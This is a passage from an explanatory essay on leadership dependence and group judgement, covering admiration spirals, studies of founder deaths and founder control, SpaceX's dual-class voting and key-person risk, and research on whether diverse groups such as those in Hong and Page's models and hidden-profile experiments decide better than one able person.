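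Yudkowsky compares the growth of admiration to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each split atom causes fewer than one further split on average. A spiral begins, according to LessWrong's *Affective death spiral*, when each good thing said about somebody leads to more than one further good thing. If each unit of admiration produces k more, one unit grows to a total of 1 + k + k² + …, or 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. The total is twice the original admiration at k = 0.5 and ten times at k = 0.9. If k is 1 or more, admiration keeps growing until something else stops it.

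Nobody seems to have measured k for any leader. Nisbett and Wilson's films provide some evidence on half of the loop, the effect of liking someone on ratings of his other qualities. Measured in standard deviations, the warm film raised ratings of the instructor's looks and of his accent by roughly half as much as it raised liking for him. Suppose that rating one such quality a standard deviation higher raised liking by another 0.3 standard deviations (an invented figure). Then k would be about 0.3 for the two qualities together and about 1.5 for ten, so a spiral would be more likely when people admire someone for many things at once. That fits Stuart Armstrong's suggestion, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, that people should split a grand theory into separate claims and judge each one alone.

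The idea of a spiral of admiration is hard to test against history, because any passionate following looks like one afterwards. Yudkowsky jokes about this, telling readers that if they look for spirals, they will see much that seems to confirm his theory. Some followers may also be right, because a leader who keeps succeeding gives them new reasons for admiration.

To separate these explanations, researchers could give randomly chosen people one true, favourable fact about an obscure founder, then ask them every week for several months to rate the founder's honesty, judgement and other unrelated qualities, with no further news. Under an ordinary halo effect, the gap between their ratings and a control group's would stay the same or shrink, while under a spiral it would widen. A spiral should also divide people into mild admirers and devotees, with few in between. In Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan's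 experiment, quiz players strongly preferred to use prestige from the same topic, which is some evidence that k is usually below 1.

### Critics who do speak up

Theranos and FTX are famous because somebody exposed them. The record leaves out frauds that nobody has found and honest founders whose doubters were wrong. If Alameda's success had been real, few people would remember the executives who quit in 2018, and those few might cite them as people who failed to recognise a genius.

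Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied a broader sample of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. So the people whose job is to check for fraud often aren't the ones who find it. This sample too includes only frauds that came to light.

Many admired people face plenty of public criticism. Investors who sold Tesla's shares short lost about $40 billion in 2020, by one market research firm's estimate, so Musk's critics were not silent, though they were wrong about the share price that year. Yudkowsky has faced criticism from people who share many of his concerns. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, posted on effective altruism's main forum, responds to repeated claims that he had an exceptional record of predictions about technology, and argues that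 his older ones turned out to be wrong.

Short sellers have a reason to criticise a company because they profit if its share price falls, and forum writers can publish criticism without anyone's permission. But Theranos and FTX were private companies, so outsiders had few ways to profit from their doubts and little reliable information to support them. Fame may even bring a leader more criticism, while the people who could see the accounts still say nothing.

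## What happens to an organisation that depends on one person?

When people inside and outside an organisation keep their doubts about its leader to themselves, the organisation depends more heavily on that leader being right. Key-person risk is the harm it would suffer if the leader left, died or made serious mistakes. A company can lose a good leader or be stuck with one whose judgement has failed, and boards often increase one of these risks by guarding against the other.

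To keep a founder from leaving, a board may offer more shares, extra votes and more freedom to make decisions, but these make the founder harder to dismiss later. If the board keeps the power to dismiss, it may wrongly dismiss the founder, or the founder may leave for somewhere with more freedom. Able deputies help with both dangers, but a good deputy is also a possible replacement, so an insecure leader has a reason not to hire one.

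Suppose that losing a founder costs a company $4 billion, and keeping one whose judgement has failed costs $6 billion. Suppose also that, over ten years, a founder whom nobody can dismiss has a 10% chance of leaving or dying, while one whom the board can dismiss has a 30% chance of leaving, dying or being dismissed by mistake. If the second founder's judgement fails, the board replaces them, which also costs $4 billion.

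With a 30% chance that judgement fails, the expected cost is $2.2 billion for the secure founder (0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 6) and $2.4 billion for the other (0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 4). With a 50% chance, the costs are $3.4 billion and $3.2 billion. Secure control is the better choice when the chance of failure is below 40%. That chance presumably rises when a founder starts making decisions in fields where they have no record, so secure control may become the worse choice over time.

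### When a founder dies

Because deaths rarely depend on profits, they are a better guide than resignations to how much a company depends on its leader. Becker and Hvide (2015), in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, used the deaths of Norwegian founders as follows:

1. They took companies founded between 1999 and 2007 in which one person owned more than half the shares and which had at least one employee in the first year. There were 16,127 of these, and in 205 the founder died before the end of 2010.
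2. They matched each of the 205 with a similar company, started in the same year, whose founder lived.
3. They compared how the two groups changed after the death.

A founder's death reduced company survival by about 25% and doubled the probability of bankruptcy. Sales fell steeply, and employment fell by less. Becker and Hvide had expected the companies to dip and then recover, but the companies showed no sign of recovering after four or five years.

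The two groups had performed similarly until the founder's death, which suggests that the damage did not come from a dying founder's earlier neglect. Heirs who closed healthy companies they didn't want to run might account for some closures, but not for the bankruptcies, in which creditors take over. The death of a founder who ran the company also did much more damage than the death of a hired chief executive, which suggests that the harm did not come only from a sudden change at the top.

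Most of these companies were tiny. The University of Warwick reported that those in an earlier version of the study averaged two employees in their first year. The 2015 paper found weaker effects in companies more than seven years old, and none in the largest fifth, which had more than about eight employees. Becker and Hvide suspected that these larger companies differed too much from one another for an effect to show.

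The published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), supports that suspicion. According to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, it covers nearly 1,500 deaths in a database of 73,000 companies and counts anyone who owned at least 10% at the start as a founder. Among the larger start-ups, a founder's death reduced sales by about 60% on average. But these companies were large only compared with other start-ups, and the study can't show what would happen to a company with thousands of engineers.

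Dependence on a founder can also be costly while the founder is alive and well. Medeiros (2021) found that when a founder of a Brazilian start-up died, the company's probability of defaulting on its debts rose by 7 percentage points, mainly where the founder was also a manager. A bank that knows this may lend less to companies that depend on a founder, or charge them more.

### Why share prices sometimes rise when a leader dies

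When the leader of a listed company dies unexpectedly, researchers can see how investors react. Becker and Hvide describe a 1985 study of 53 American companies that had lost a senior executive. Share prices fell on average when a chief executive died, but rose when the chief executive was also the founder. Francisco Pérez-González found the same in more recent data.

In 2010 Jesus Salas reported that share prices rose by an average of 6.8% after the unexpected deaths of executives who had served for more than ten years and whose companies' shares had recently done badly. When Armand Hammer died in 1990 at the age of 92, after 33 years in charge of Occidental Petroleum, its shares rose by roughly 9%. The company had recently paid for a museum to house his art collection.

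Investors in these companies seem to have felt stuck with a leader nobody could remove. But a share price can rise after a leader's death even if everyone expects the successor to be worse. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion under its founder and would be worth $9.8 billion under a less able successor. A rival would pay $13 billion for it, but the founder refuses to sell. If the founder dies and investors see a 20% chance of a sale, the company's value rises to about $10.4 billion (0.8 × 9.8 + 0.2 × 13).

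Investors react more strongly to a chief executive's sudden death than they used to. Timothy Quigley, Craig Crossland and Robert Campbell studied 240 such deaths in American companies between 1950 and 2009, and found that share prices moved further, up or down, in later decades. This shows that investors increasingly believe the person in charge matters. They may be right, or they may be giving leaders too much credit, as other people do.

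The results for start-ups and listed companies are compatible. In a young company, the founder may be the only person who knows the customers or the product. By the time a company is listed, it usually has deputies, and its founder may have stayed on more because of voting power than ability.

### Power and the spread of results

A powerful leader's good and bad decisions both have larger effects, because colleagues can't moderate them. Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira tested this in 2005 with data on more than 300 large American companies in the 1990s. They counted chief executives as more powerful if those executives had founded the company, were the only manager on its board, or also held the titles of chair and president. Companies with powerful chief executives had more variable results and were among both the best and the worst performers.

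Some of this may not be the leaders' doing. Founders tend to run younger companies in volatile industries, and a company in such an industry may give its chief executive more power so that it can react faster. Statistical adjustments can account for some of these differences, but not for everything that makes a business risky.

More variable results change who gains and who loses, even if the average is the same. Suppose two companies each start the year with $100 million in assets and must repay lenders $80 million at the end. Good and bad years are equally likely.

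| | Steady company | Bold company |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets in a bad year | +4% | −32% |
| Return on assets in a good year | +12% | +48% |
| Average return | 8% | 8% |
| Lenders receive | $80 million either way | $68 million or $80 million |
| Shareholders keep | $24 million or $32 million | nothing or $68 million |

The shareholders of the bold company end up with $34 million on average, compared with $28 million at the steady one. The extra $6 million comes from the lenders, who receive only $74 million on average. Shareholders can't lose more than they put in, so in the worst case lenders bear part of the loss, and the staff may lose their jobs. Lenders who expect this will charge the bold company more interest, but employees can rarely demand higher pay for working there.

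Variable results also hurt anyone who has all their wealth in one company. Suppose both companies have no debt and reinvest everything. After one bad year and one good year, the steady company has grown by 16% (1.04 × 1.12 ≈ 1.16) and the bold one by less than 1% (0.68 × 1.48 ≈ 1.006).

### Do start-ups do better when founders give up control?

In a 2017 paper, Noam Wasserman compared 6,130 American start-ups. Those whose founder was still chief executive were valued 17% to 22% lower, as were those whose founder still controlled the board. If the two reductions multiply, a company whose founder kept both forms of control would be worth about 31% to 39% less than one whose founder had given up both.

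Wasserman's explanation is that founders need money and skilled people to grow, and have to give up control to get them. But the cause may run the other way, because companies with the best prospects attract investors who insist on board seats. The valuations are also investors' estimates, and investors may prefer companies they control. A founder can sensibly accept a lower valuation, since many people start companies to be in charge.

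Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, came closer to measuring cause and effect, and estimated that replacing founders improved start-ups' performance. Start-ups that replace a founder do worse than others, but they may replace founders because they are already struggling. To allow for this, they used changes that 14 American states made between 1995 and 2016 to their laws on non-compete agreements, which stop people from leaving a company to join a competitor. These changes affected how many outside executives were available to hire, and so how easily investors could replace a founder, regardless of how any particular start-up was doing.

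The method works only if the laws affected start-ups mainly through the supply of executives. The laws may also have made it easier or harder to hire engineers, which could affect performance whoever was in charge. The estimate also applies only to founders whom investors were willing to replace once they could find a successor.

Start-ups suffer when founders die but benefit when investors replace them, because investors choose which founders to replace and when, whereas death removes good and bad founders alike and leaves no time to find a successor. A company can therefore depend heavily on its founder at one stage and benefit from a replacement at another.

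### SpaceX and Nvidia

SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June 2026 and raised about $85.7 billion, according to *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). American companies have to describe the risks to investors before they list. SpaceX called itself "highly dependent" on Elon Musk in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed nine days before the listing. It has no life insurance on him, and he does not work there full time because he also runs Tesla and is involved in other ventures. SpaceX added that finding a successor "could be lengthy and uncertain".

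Lawyers write these warnings broadly to protect companies from lawsuits, so they are weak evidence of how badly SpaceX would cope without Musk. The lack of life insurance on Musk also matters little. Based on the filing's figures, the company is worth about $1.8 trillion, so if his departure cut that by a tenth, shareholders would lose about $180 billion, far more than any life insurer would pay.

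The voting rules are much better evidence, because they will decide what happens if shareholders lose faith in Musk:

- The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten. Musk owns a little under half of all shares, counting his options, and has about 82% of the votes.
- Class B holders elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists.
- Only a vote of the Class B holders can remove Musk from the board or from his positions as chief executive and chairman, and he owns most of the Class B shares.
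- Shareholders need 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price, to sue directors on the company's behalf. They need 3% of the voting shares to put most proposals to a vote.
- SpaceX does not have to have a majority of independent directors, or a fully independent committee to set executives' pay.

Before SpaceX's listing, public pension officials complained that "as a mathematical matter" Musk could be fired only if he voted against himself (Fortune (2026)). The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, told the company that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice" (CII (2026)).

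Musk could lose most of his financial stake and still keep this control. If one person owns all the ten-vote shares and every other share has one vote, that person needs only one eleventh of the shares, or about 9%, for half of the votes. Other people own some of SpaceX's Class B shares, but these generally become Class A shares when their owners sell them, which raises the voting power of the remaining Class B holders.

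SpaceX has therefore done a lot to keep Musk and very little to protect itself if his judgement fails. One argument for this is that developing reusable rockets took years of failures, which impatient shareholders might not have tolerated. Another is that investors who dislike the terms can pay less for their shares or not buy any.

Buyers of SpaceX shares are trusting Musk with more than rockets. In February 2026, SpaceX absorbed his artificial intelligence company xAI, which owns the social network X. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that AI received $12.7 billion of the $20.7 billion that the combined businesses invested in 2025. The AI business lost $6.4 billion that year, while the satellite internet business made $4.4 billion. Early losses are normal in a new business and don't show that the investment is a mistake. But if it is a mistake, outside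 shareholders can't stop it. US federal agencies, which provided about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, are also exposed because they rely on its services.

At the chipmaker Nvidia, the worry is losing Jensen Huang, who has run the company since he co-founded it in 1993 and turned 63 in 2026. Shareholders could remove him if they wanted to, because he owns less than 4% of the company and each share carries one vote. Quigley (2026) argued in *Nvidia*, a November podcast from the business school IMD, that boards must plan for succession so that no chief executive becomes irreplaceable.

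Succession planning can also cause problems, especially if a board names the successor early. When General Electric chose Jeff Immelt to succeed Jack Welch in 2000, the two other candidates soon left to run Home Depot and 3M. A board can reduce this risk by preparing several people without ranking them in public. But then outsiders can't tell whether a company has a careful plan or none, which makes it hard to judge how well prepared Nvidia is.

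### The case for founder control

The best evidence in favour of founders comes from share prices. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach found that an investor who put equal amounts into large American companies run by their founders would have beaten a standard benchmark by 8.3% a year from 1993 to 2002. After he adjusted for differences between the companies and their chief executives, the advantage was 4.4% a year. Over ten years, a 4.4% advantage would leave an investor with about one and a half times as much money as investing in the benchmark would. The founders' companies also spent more on research and equipment.

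This result is much less vulnerable to survivorship bias, the error of studying only those who succeeded, than a list of famous founders would be, because an investor following this strategy would also have owned the founder-led companies that later did badly. A founder's known ability should already be reflected in the share price, so the result means that these founders did better than investors expected, not just that they were good. But it covers only one decade, which included the technology boom, and only founders who had kept their jobs while their companies grew large. Many others had already failed or lost control.

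In his September 2024 essay *Founder Mode*, the investor Paul Graham argued that founders should stay involved in the details and talk directly to people several levels below them. He had heard Brian Chesky, a co-founder of Airbnb, describe how badly things went when Chesky followed the usual advice to hire good people and leave them alone. Talking directly to engineers could help with the silence described earlier, because middle managers would find it harder to mislead the boss. At Nokia, it might have shown top managers how late the software was. But engineers who are in awe of the founder, or afraid, may also report only good news.

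Graham admitted that nobody yet knew exactly what founder mode was, and predicted that founders who couldn't delegate would use it as an excuse. His evidence was mostly the experience of Chesky and other successful founders, so it is much more prone to survivorship bias than Fahlenbrach's.

Founder mode still has defenders, including Shontell (2026), the editor-in-chief of *Fortune*. She argues in *Why the AI age calls for 'founder mode'* that artificial intelligence is changing business so quickly that companies need leaders who stay close to the work, act on conviction and question inherited assumptions. She applies the term to hired chief executives too, such as Nikesh Arora, who took over the security company Palo Alto Networks 13 years after others founded it. If hired managers can work this way, the success of founder mode is not a reason to give founders permanent control.

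Shontell's examples are also mostly people who are doing well now. Adam Neumann, a founder of the office company WeWork, was hands-on and had plenty of conviction, and his shares gave him extra votes. WeWork's valuation fell from $47 billion to about $8 billion in 2019, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Shontell calls Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of Uber, perhaps the most hardcore embodiment of founder mode. Uber's investors forced him out as chief executive in 2017, and the company later became profitable without him. A fair test of founder mode would have to include such cases, though neither of these refutes it.

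Admirers of founders often cite Apple, whose board took the Macintosh division away from Steve Jobs in 1985. Jobs left, and by 1997 the company was close to bankruptcy and needed him back. The board may have made a terrible mistake, but Jobs ran two other companies while he was away, and nobody knows whether he would have done as well at Apple without that experience.

Even if a fair comparison found that founders earn higher profits than hired managers, it would not show that founders should be impossible to dismiss. Suppose half of all founders raise their company's return on assets by 4 percentage points compared with a hired manager, and the other half lower it by 4. If boards replace all the founders who lower it, the remaining founder-led companies will outperform those run by hired managers by 4 points, although founders are no better than hired managers on average. That advantage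 would exist only because boards could dismiss founders, and giving every founder permanent control would eliminate it.

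## Do groups with different views decide better than one able person?

Giving a founder lasting control of a company makes most sense if the founder decides better than a group would. How likely that is depends on the kind of decision. Numerical estimates, such as next year's sales, are the easiest to analyse because a group can average its members' answers.

### Averaging different estimates

Scott Page, a social scientist who studies complex systems, gave the name "diversity prediction theorem" to an old result in statistics. For any set of estimates,

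squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates.

The variance here measures how much the group members disagree. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let t be the truth, x one person's estimate and m the mean of all the estimates. This person's error has two parts: x − t = (x − m) + (m − t).
2. Squaring both sides gives (x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)².
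3. Now average over everyone. The first term on the right becomes the variance. The middle term becomes zero, because distances above and below the mean cancel out. The last term is the same for everybody.
4. So the average squared error equals the variance plus the squared error of the mean. Subtracting the variance from both sides gives the theorem.

Suppose the truth is 100 and three managers estimate 70, 100 and 160. Their squared errors are 900, 0 and 3,600, which average 1,500. The mean estimate is 110, and the estimates differ from it by 40, 10 and 50, so the variance is (1,600 + 100 + 2,500)/3 = 1,400. The theorem gives 1,500 − 1,400 = 100, which is the square of the mean's error of 10.

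Since a variance is never negative, the squared error of the mean is never larger than the average squared error of the members. It can still be larger than the best member's, as it is here, because the second manager was exactly right. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Joshua Becker, 2018) describes a 1944 survey that asked soldiers when the Second World War would end in an armistice. Their mean answer was more accurate than 85% of the individual answers. About one soldier in seven therefore did at least as well as the crowd, but nobody could have known which ones.

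Under the theorem, more disagreement is guaranteed to make a group more accurate only if the members' average squared error stays the same. If a fourth manager joins and says 300, the variance rises from 1,400 to about 7,800, but the average squared error rises even more, from 1,500 to about 11,100, and the mean is now wrong by 57.5. If the fourth manager says 60 instead, the mean is wrong by only 2.5. That estimate is further from the truth than two of the other three, but it helps because the group's mean was too high.

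Now let the original three managers each move halfway towards one of them, whom they regard as the leader, before anyone takes the average.

| Leader's estimate | Estimates afterwards | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 70, 100, 160 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 100 |
| 160 | 115, 130, 160 | 1,575 | 350 | 1,225 |
| 100 | 85, 100, 130 | 375 | 350 | 25 |
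| 70 | 70, 85, 115 | 450 | 350 | 100 |

Deference reduces disagreement by the same amount whoever leads. It helps the group if the leader is right about this question and does a lot of damage if the leader is the one who said 160. If the leader is the one who said 70, the group is no worse off, because the leader's error offsets the group's error in the opposite direction.

If each manager is equally likely to be the leader, the squared error of the mean averages 450, more than four times what it was without deference. In general, when everyone moves halfway towards a randomly chosen member's estimate, the expected squared error of the mean rises by a quarter of the variance of the original estimates. A group that defers therefore needs a leader who is more accurate than its typical member on the question being decided, and success in another field is often weak evidence of that.

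### When people see each other's estimates

In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues published an experiment in which people in groups of 12 made estimates, saw one another's answers and revised their own. The answers became more alike but the group's average did not improve, and the researchers concluded that social influence undermines the wisdom of crowds. But by the diversity prediction theorem, if the variance fell and the error of the average stayed the same, the average member must have become more accurate. A later analysis of the same data confirmed this.

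Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola then tested whether it matters who sees whose answers, in an experiment published in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online and paid them for accuracy. The tasks included estimating the number of sweets in a jar, the calories in a meal, and the percentage of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. The experiment had three conditions:

- In 13 groups of 40, everyone had the same number of connections to other members.
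- In another 13 groups of 40, one randomly chosen member had far more connections than anyone else.
- In eight control groups of 40, people saw nobody else's answers.

Everyone first answered alone. People in the first two conditions then saw the average answer of the members they were connected to and revised their answer twice. The control groups also had two chances to revise. Nobody knew how the network was arranged or that anyone was at the centre of it.

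In the groups without a central person, the standard deviation of the answers fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23%. The error of the group's mean fell by 10%. That error did not change in the control groups, so thinking again does not explain the improvement. The likely reason is that people who were further from the truth changed their answers more, which gave accurate people more influence on the final average. The correlation between a person's first error and the size of their revision was 0.41, and still 0.25 after the researchers allowed for how far the person's answer had been from their neighbours' answers.

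Overall, groups with a central person did not reliably become more or less accurate. When the central person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the group's mean answer fell by 43%, and when it pulled the group away, the error rose by 19%. Sorting the results by the direction of the pull makes some difference between these figures almost inevitable. The more informative result is that groups closely followed a person chosen at random. The gap between the central person's first answer and the group's mean correlated at 0.92 with how far the mean then moved.

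The central person had this influence only because so many people saw their answer, since nobody had any reason to admire them. An admired leader might have more. But real leaders are not chosen at random, and one who is good at the task would pull the group towards the truth more often than away from it.

The evidence for improvement in the groups without a central person is weaker. In Becker's second experiment, on financial forecasts, individuals became more accurate but the group's average did not. Becker suggests that financial forecasts may be too noisy to show a small improvement.

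Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation, the concentration of influence in a few people, the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, found that centralisation can make a group's estimates better or worse. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the one by Becker, Brackbill and Centola. Groups whose members had equal influence did better when the first estimates roughly followed a bell curve, while groups with more concentrated influence did better when a few estimates were far too high, as often happens when people guess large numbers.

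For example, suppose that nine people correctly say 100 and one says 2,000. Their mean is 290. If everyone moves halfway towards a randomly chosen leader, the mean improves to 195 nine times out of ten, but rises to 1,145 when the leader is the person who said 2,000. The group is usually closer to the truth with a leader, although its average squared error is more than three times as large. Taking the median, the middle estimate, would give exactly 100 without a leader.

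### Can varied problem solvers beat the best ones?

A team that has to design a valve cannot average its members' designs. It needs to find one that works. For problems like this, the best-known argument for diversity comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They began with a computer simulation:

1. Each of 2,000 points on a circle has a random value, and the task is to find the highest.
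2. Each problem solver is a short program with three different step sizes between 1 and 20, such as 4, 12 and 13. It tries its steps in turn, moves whenever one leads to a higher value, and stops when none of them does. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 such programs.
3. A program's ability is the average value of the points at which it stops, over all starting points.
4. A team of the ten best programs competes with a team of ten chosen at random. When one member of a team gets stuck, the others carry on from there.

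The random teams did better than the teams of the best problem solvers. In The University Record's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, Page says this is because the best problem solvers tend to think alike and so may not be very effective as a group. When the mathematician Abigail Thompson reran the simulation, three of the ten best programs used the same steps, 6, 10 and 17, in different orders. Programs with the same steps get stuck at the same points, so the second and third programs add nothing to the first.

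Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which later became known as "diversity trumps ability". Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that meets its conditions. Three solvers look for the best of four options:

| Starting option | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | moves to b | stays | moves to b |
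| b | 0.50 | stays | moves to c | stays |
| c | 0.75 | moves to d | stays | stays |
| d | 1.00 | stays | stays | stays |

Solver 1 reaches an average value of 0.75 over the four starting points, and the other two solvers each average about 0.69. A team of identical copies of Solver 1 does no better than 0.75, because every copy that starts at a or b gets stuck at b. But Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach d, since each can continue where the other is stuck. In *Making the Difference*, Page calls this superadditivity, because the combination achieves more than its parts. Even Solvers 2 and 3 together reach 0.81, which beats any number of copies of the best solver.

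The theorem assumes that all solvers agree on which options are better and that none of them ever makes things worse. It also assumes that each solver fails to find the best option from some starting points, but that some solver can improve on the group's current option whenever it isn't the best. One solver must be better on average than all the others. Under these conditions, a large enough team of randomly chosen solvers beats an equally large team of the best ones.

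#### Thompson's criticism and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Thompson (2014) argues that the theorem that diversity trumps ability is wrong as stated because it needs a further condition, that no two options have the same value. Thompson also argues that the corrected theorem is trivial, since its conditions already guarantee that all the solvers together succeed and that the best one alone sometimes fails.

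Thompson uses a die to explain how the theorem turns this into a contest between two teams. Each face stands for one of six solvers, and Solver 1 is the best. The first team comes from 50 rolls. It almost certainly contains all six solvers (the chance of missing one is less than one in a thousand), and a team with all six always finds the best option. The second team is the 50 best solvers from 10,000 rolls. They are all copies of Solver 1, so the team sometimes fails. The "diverse" team wins because it contains the best solver as well as the other five.

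Page wrote in a 2007 book that the claim was true "just as 1+1=2 is true", and applied it to choosing 200 employees from thousands of applicants. Thompson is right that the theorem does not support that advice. A company cannot hire 50 identical copies of its best applicant, and two able engineers do not get stuck in exactly the same places.

The simulation does not need identical copies, so Thompson criticises it on other grounds. One objection is that randomness, not diversity, explains the result. When Thompson built teams with the highest possible diversity score, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. But this is a weak test, because random teams are already very diverse by this measure. One of Thompson's random teams scored 131 out of a possible 135, while the team of the ten best performers scored 120. Raising diversity from 120 to 131 may help even if raising it from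 131 to 135 does not.

A better objection is that the simulation has little to do with ability. Neighbouring points have unrelated values, so a program that does well on one random circle has no particular skill to help it on the next. In simulations where nearby points have similar values, as similar designs often do, teams of the best performers beat diverse teams. Diverse teams became competitive again when the programs could choose from a wider range of step sizes.

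Daniel Kuehn replied to Thompson in 2017. According to Romaniega, this and other replies deal mainly with the simulation. Even a successful defence of the simulation would not answer the objection to the theorem. Romaniega adds that under the theorem's conditions a random team always reaches the right answer unanimously, which is hard to believe of any real committee. Under assumptions that Romaniega considers more realistic, including no identical copies, a similar theorem favours ability. That result also depends on its assumptions, so it does not settle whether ability or diversity matters more in practice either.

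*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicates Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models aren't a reliable guide to when. The models do show that a new team member helps by seeing a way forward where the others are stuck, and that someone less able overall may do this better than another expert of the same kind. But they don't show that a group does better than one extremely able person. A solver who always found the best option would violate the conditions of Hong and Page's theorem, and no team could do better.

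It may also matter whether people differ in their abilities or in their knowledge. In *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, Gomez and Lazer (2019) modelled the two separately. Mixing people with different abilities worked best throughout. Keeping people with similar knowledge close together worked better in the long run, because it preserved differences across the network. If real organisations work like this, a company might gain from letting separate teams develop their own ideas before it brings the teams together.

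### Facts that only one member knows

In Hong and Page's models, team members automatically share whatever they find, but real people often do not. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed how much this can harm a group's choice. They gave each member of a group only part of the information about several candidates. Psychologists now call this kind of problem a hidden profile. The facts that everybody has make the wrong candidate look best, and the group can find the right one only by combining what each member alone knows. When all members had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate, compared with only 18% when there was a hidden profile.

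Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if their members disagreed at the start, but the groups did not. When some members' information favoured one wrong candidate and other members' information favoured another, groups chose the right candidate 12% of the time, compared with 24% when everyone's information favoured the same wrong candidate. This may be partly because giving people different information did not reliably make them disagree.

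Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, therefore asked people for their preferences first and then formed the groups. Their analysis covers 135 groups of three students who had to choose one of four pilots for an airline. Each pilot had ten characteristics. Pilot C, the best, had seven good ones and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But every student saw only six characteristics per pilot:

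| | All the facts | What each student saw |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot C | 7 good, 3 bad | 3 good, 3 bad |
| Pilots A, B and D | 4 good, 6 bad | 4 good, 2 bad |

For example, all three students knew the same four good things about Pilot A, but each knew two bad things that the others did not. They studied the facts, said which pilot they preferred, handed back their sheets, and then discussed the choice until they agreed.

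| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose Pilot C |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong pilot | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one member preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Members had all the facts from the start | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The groups in the second row did better although every member was wrong. Disagreement made them talk more. Groups that disagreed discussed the choice for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for those that agreed. One group that agreed mentioned no facts, because its members stopped once they found that they all preferred the same pilot. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three preferred different pilots.

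The evidence that disagreement alone helps is not strong. If disagreement had no effect, a difference as large as that between 7% and 26% would still occur by chance about 4% of the time. The larger jump to 62% may have occurred because the students who preferred Pilot C despite misleading information were unusually good judges, since the researchers could not assign that preference at random. The students' disagreement was also genuine, and a critic assigned to argue against a plan may have less effect.

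The experiment suggests how deference to a leader can hurt a group even if the leader has excellent judgement. If the other two students adopt the leader's first preference, the group becomes like those in the first row. The leader formed that preference from one sheet of facts, and on any one sheet Pilot C looks worse than the others. When the researchers showed 83 other students one sheet each, only 11% chose C.

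In another preliminary test, however, the researchers gave 71 students the full set of facts, and 87% of them picked Pilot C on their own, compared with only 35% of the groups that had to pool their facts. A leader who questions everybody carefully and then decides alone might therefore do better than a group that discusses the facts badly. But people would have to tell the leader facts that count against the leader's favourite, which frightened or admiring employees tend not to do.

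Researchers design hidden profiles so that the facts everyone shares favor the wrong choice. In many real decisions the shared facts support the right choice, and agreeing quickly saves time without making the decision worse. But a group can't tell which kind of decision it faces until somebody has asked what the others know.

### Diversity and performance in real teams

If different views help in all these ways, diverse teams should perform better at work. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this so far in *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance*, a meta-analysis that combines the results of many earlier studies. A journal reviewed their plan before they searched in 13 languages and collected 2,638 results from 615 reports.

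They distinguished demographic diversity (such as age or nationality), job-related diversity (such as role or years in the organisation) and cognitive diversity (such as personality or level of education). All three had positive average correlations with team performance, but each was below 0.1. Even with a correlation of 0.1, we would expect a team one standard deviation more diverse than average to outperform only about 54 teams in 100, compared with 50 for an average team.

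Earlier meta-analyses also found small average correlations, though these differed in direction. One from 2012 reported correlations of −0.02 for demographic diversity, +0.05 for job-related diversity and −0.01 for differences in things like personality and values. Another, from 2010, found that cultural diversity had almost no correlation with general performance (−0.02) but a positive one with creativity (+0.16).

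An average effect near zero can hide large effects that cancel out. For example, ethnic diversity went with better performance in one study of American federal agencies and worse performance in another. Diversity may give a team more ideas while making it harder for members to work together. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 results from 38,304 teams and found that demographic diversity went with more social categorisation, in which people sort their colleagues into "us" and "them".

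Wallrich and colleagues looked for conditions under which diversity helps more. The correlations were more positive for complex tasks, for tasks that need creativity or innovation, and in cultures where people are less accepting of unequal power. The cultural difference fits the idea that different views are of little use if nobody dares to contradict the boss, but cultures differ in many other ways too. Few conditions produced substantial correlations.

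These results are limited evidence about viewpoint diversity, which means differences in what people know, what they believe and which methods they use. Two engineers of different ages and nationalities may have learned the same method from the same textbook, and two of the same age from the same town may disagree about everything important to a project. The cognitive category is closer to viewpoint diversity, but it includes differences in personality, which do not show whether anyone on a team understands the budget. A team with a wide range of education levels may also have some members who know less.

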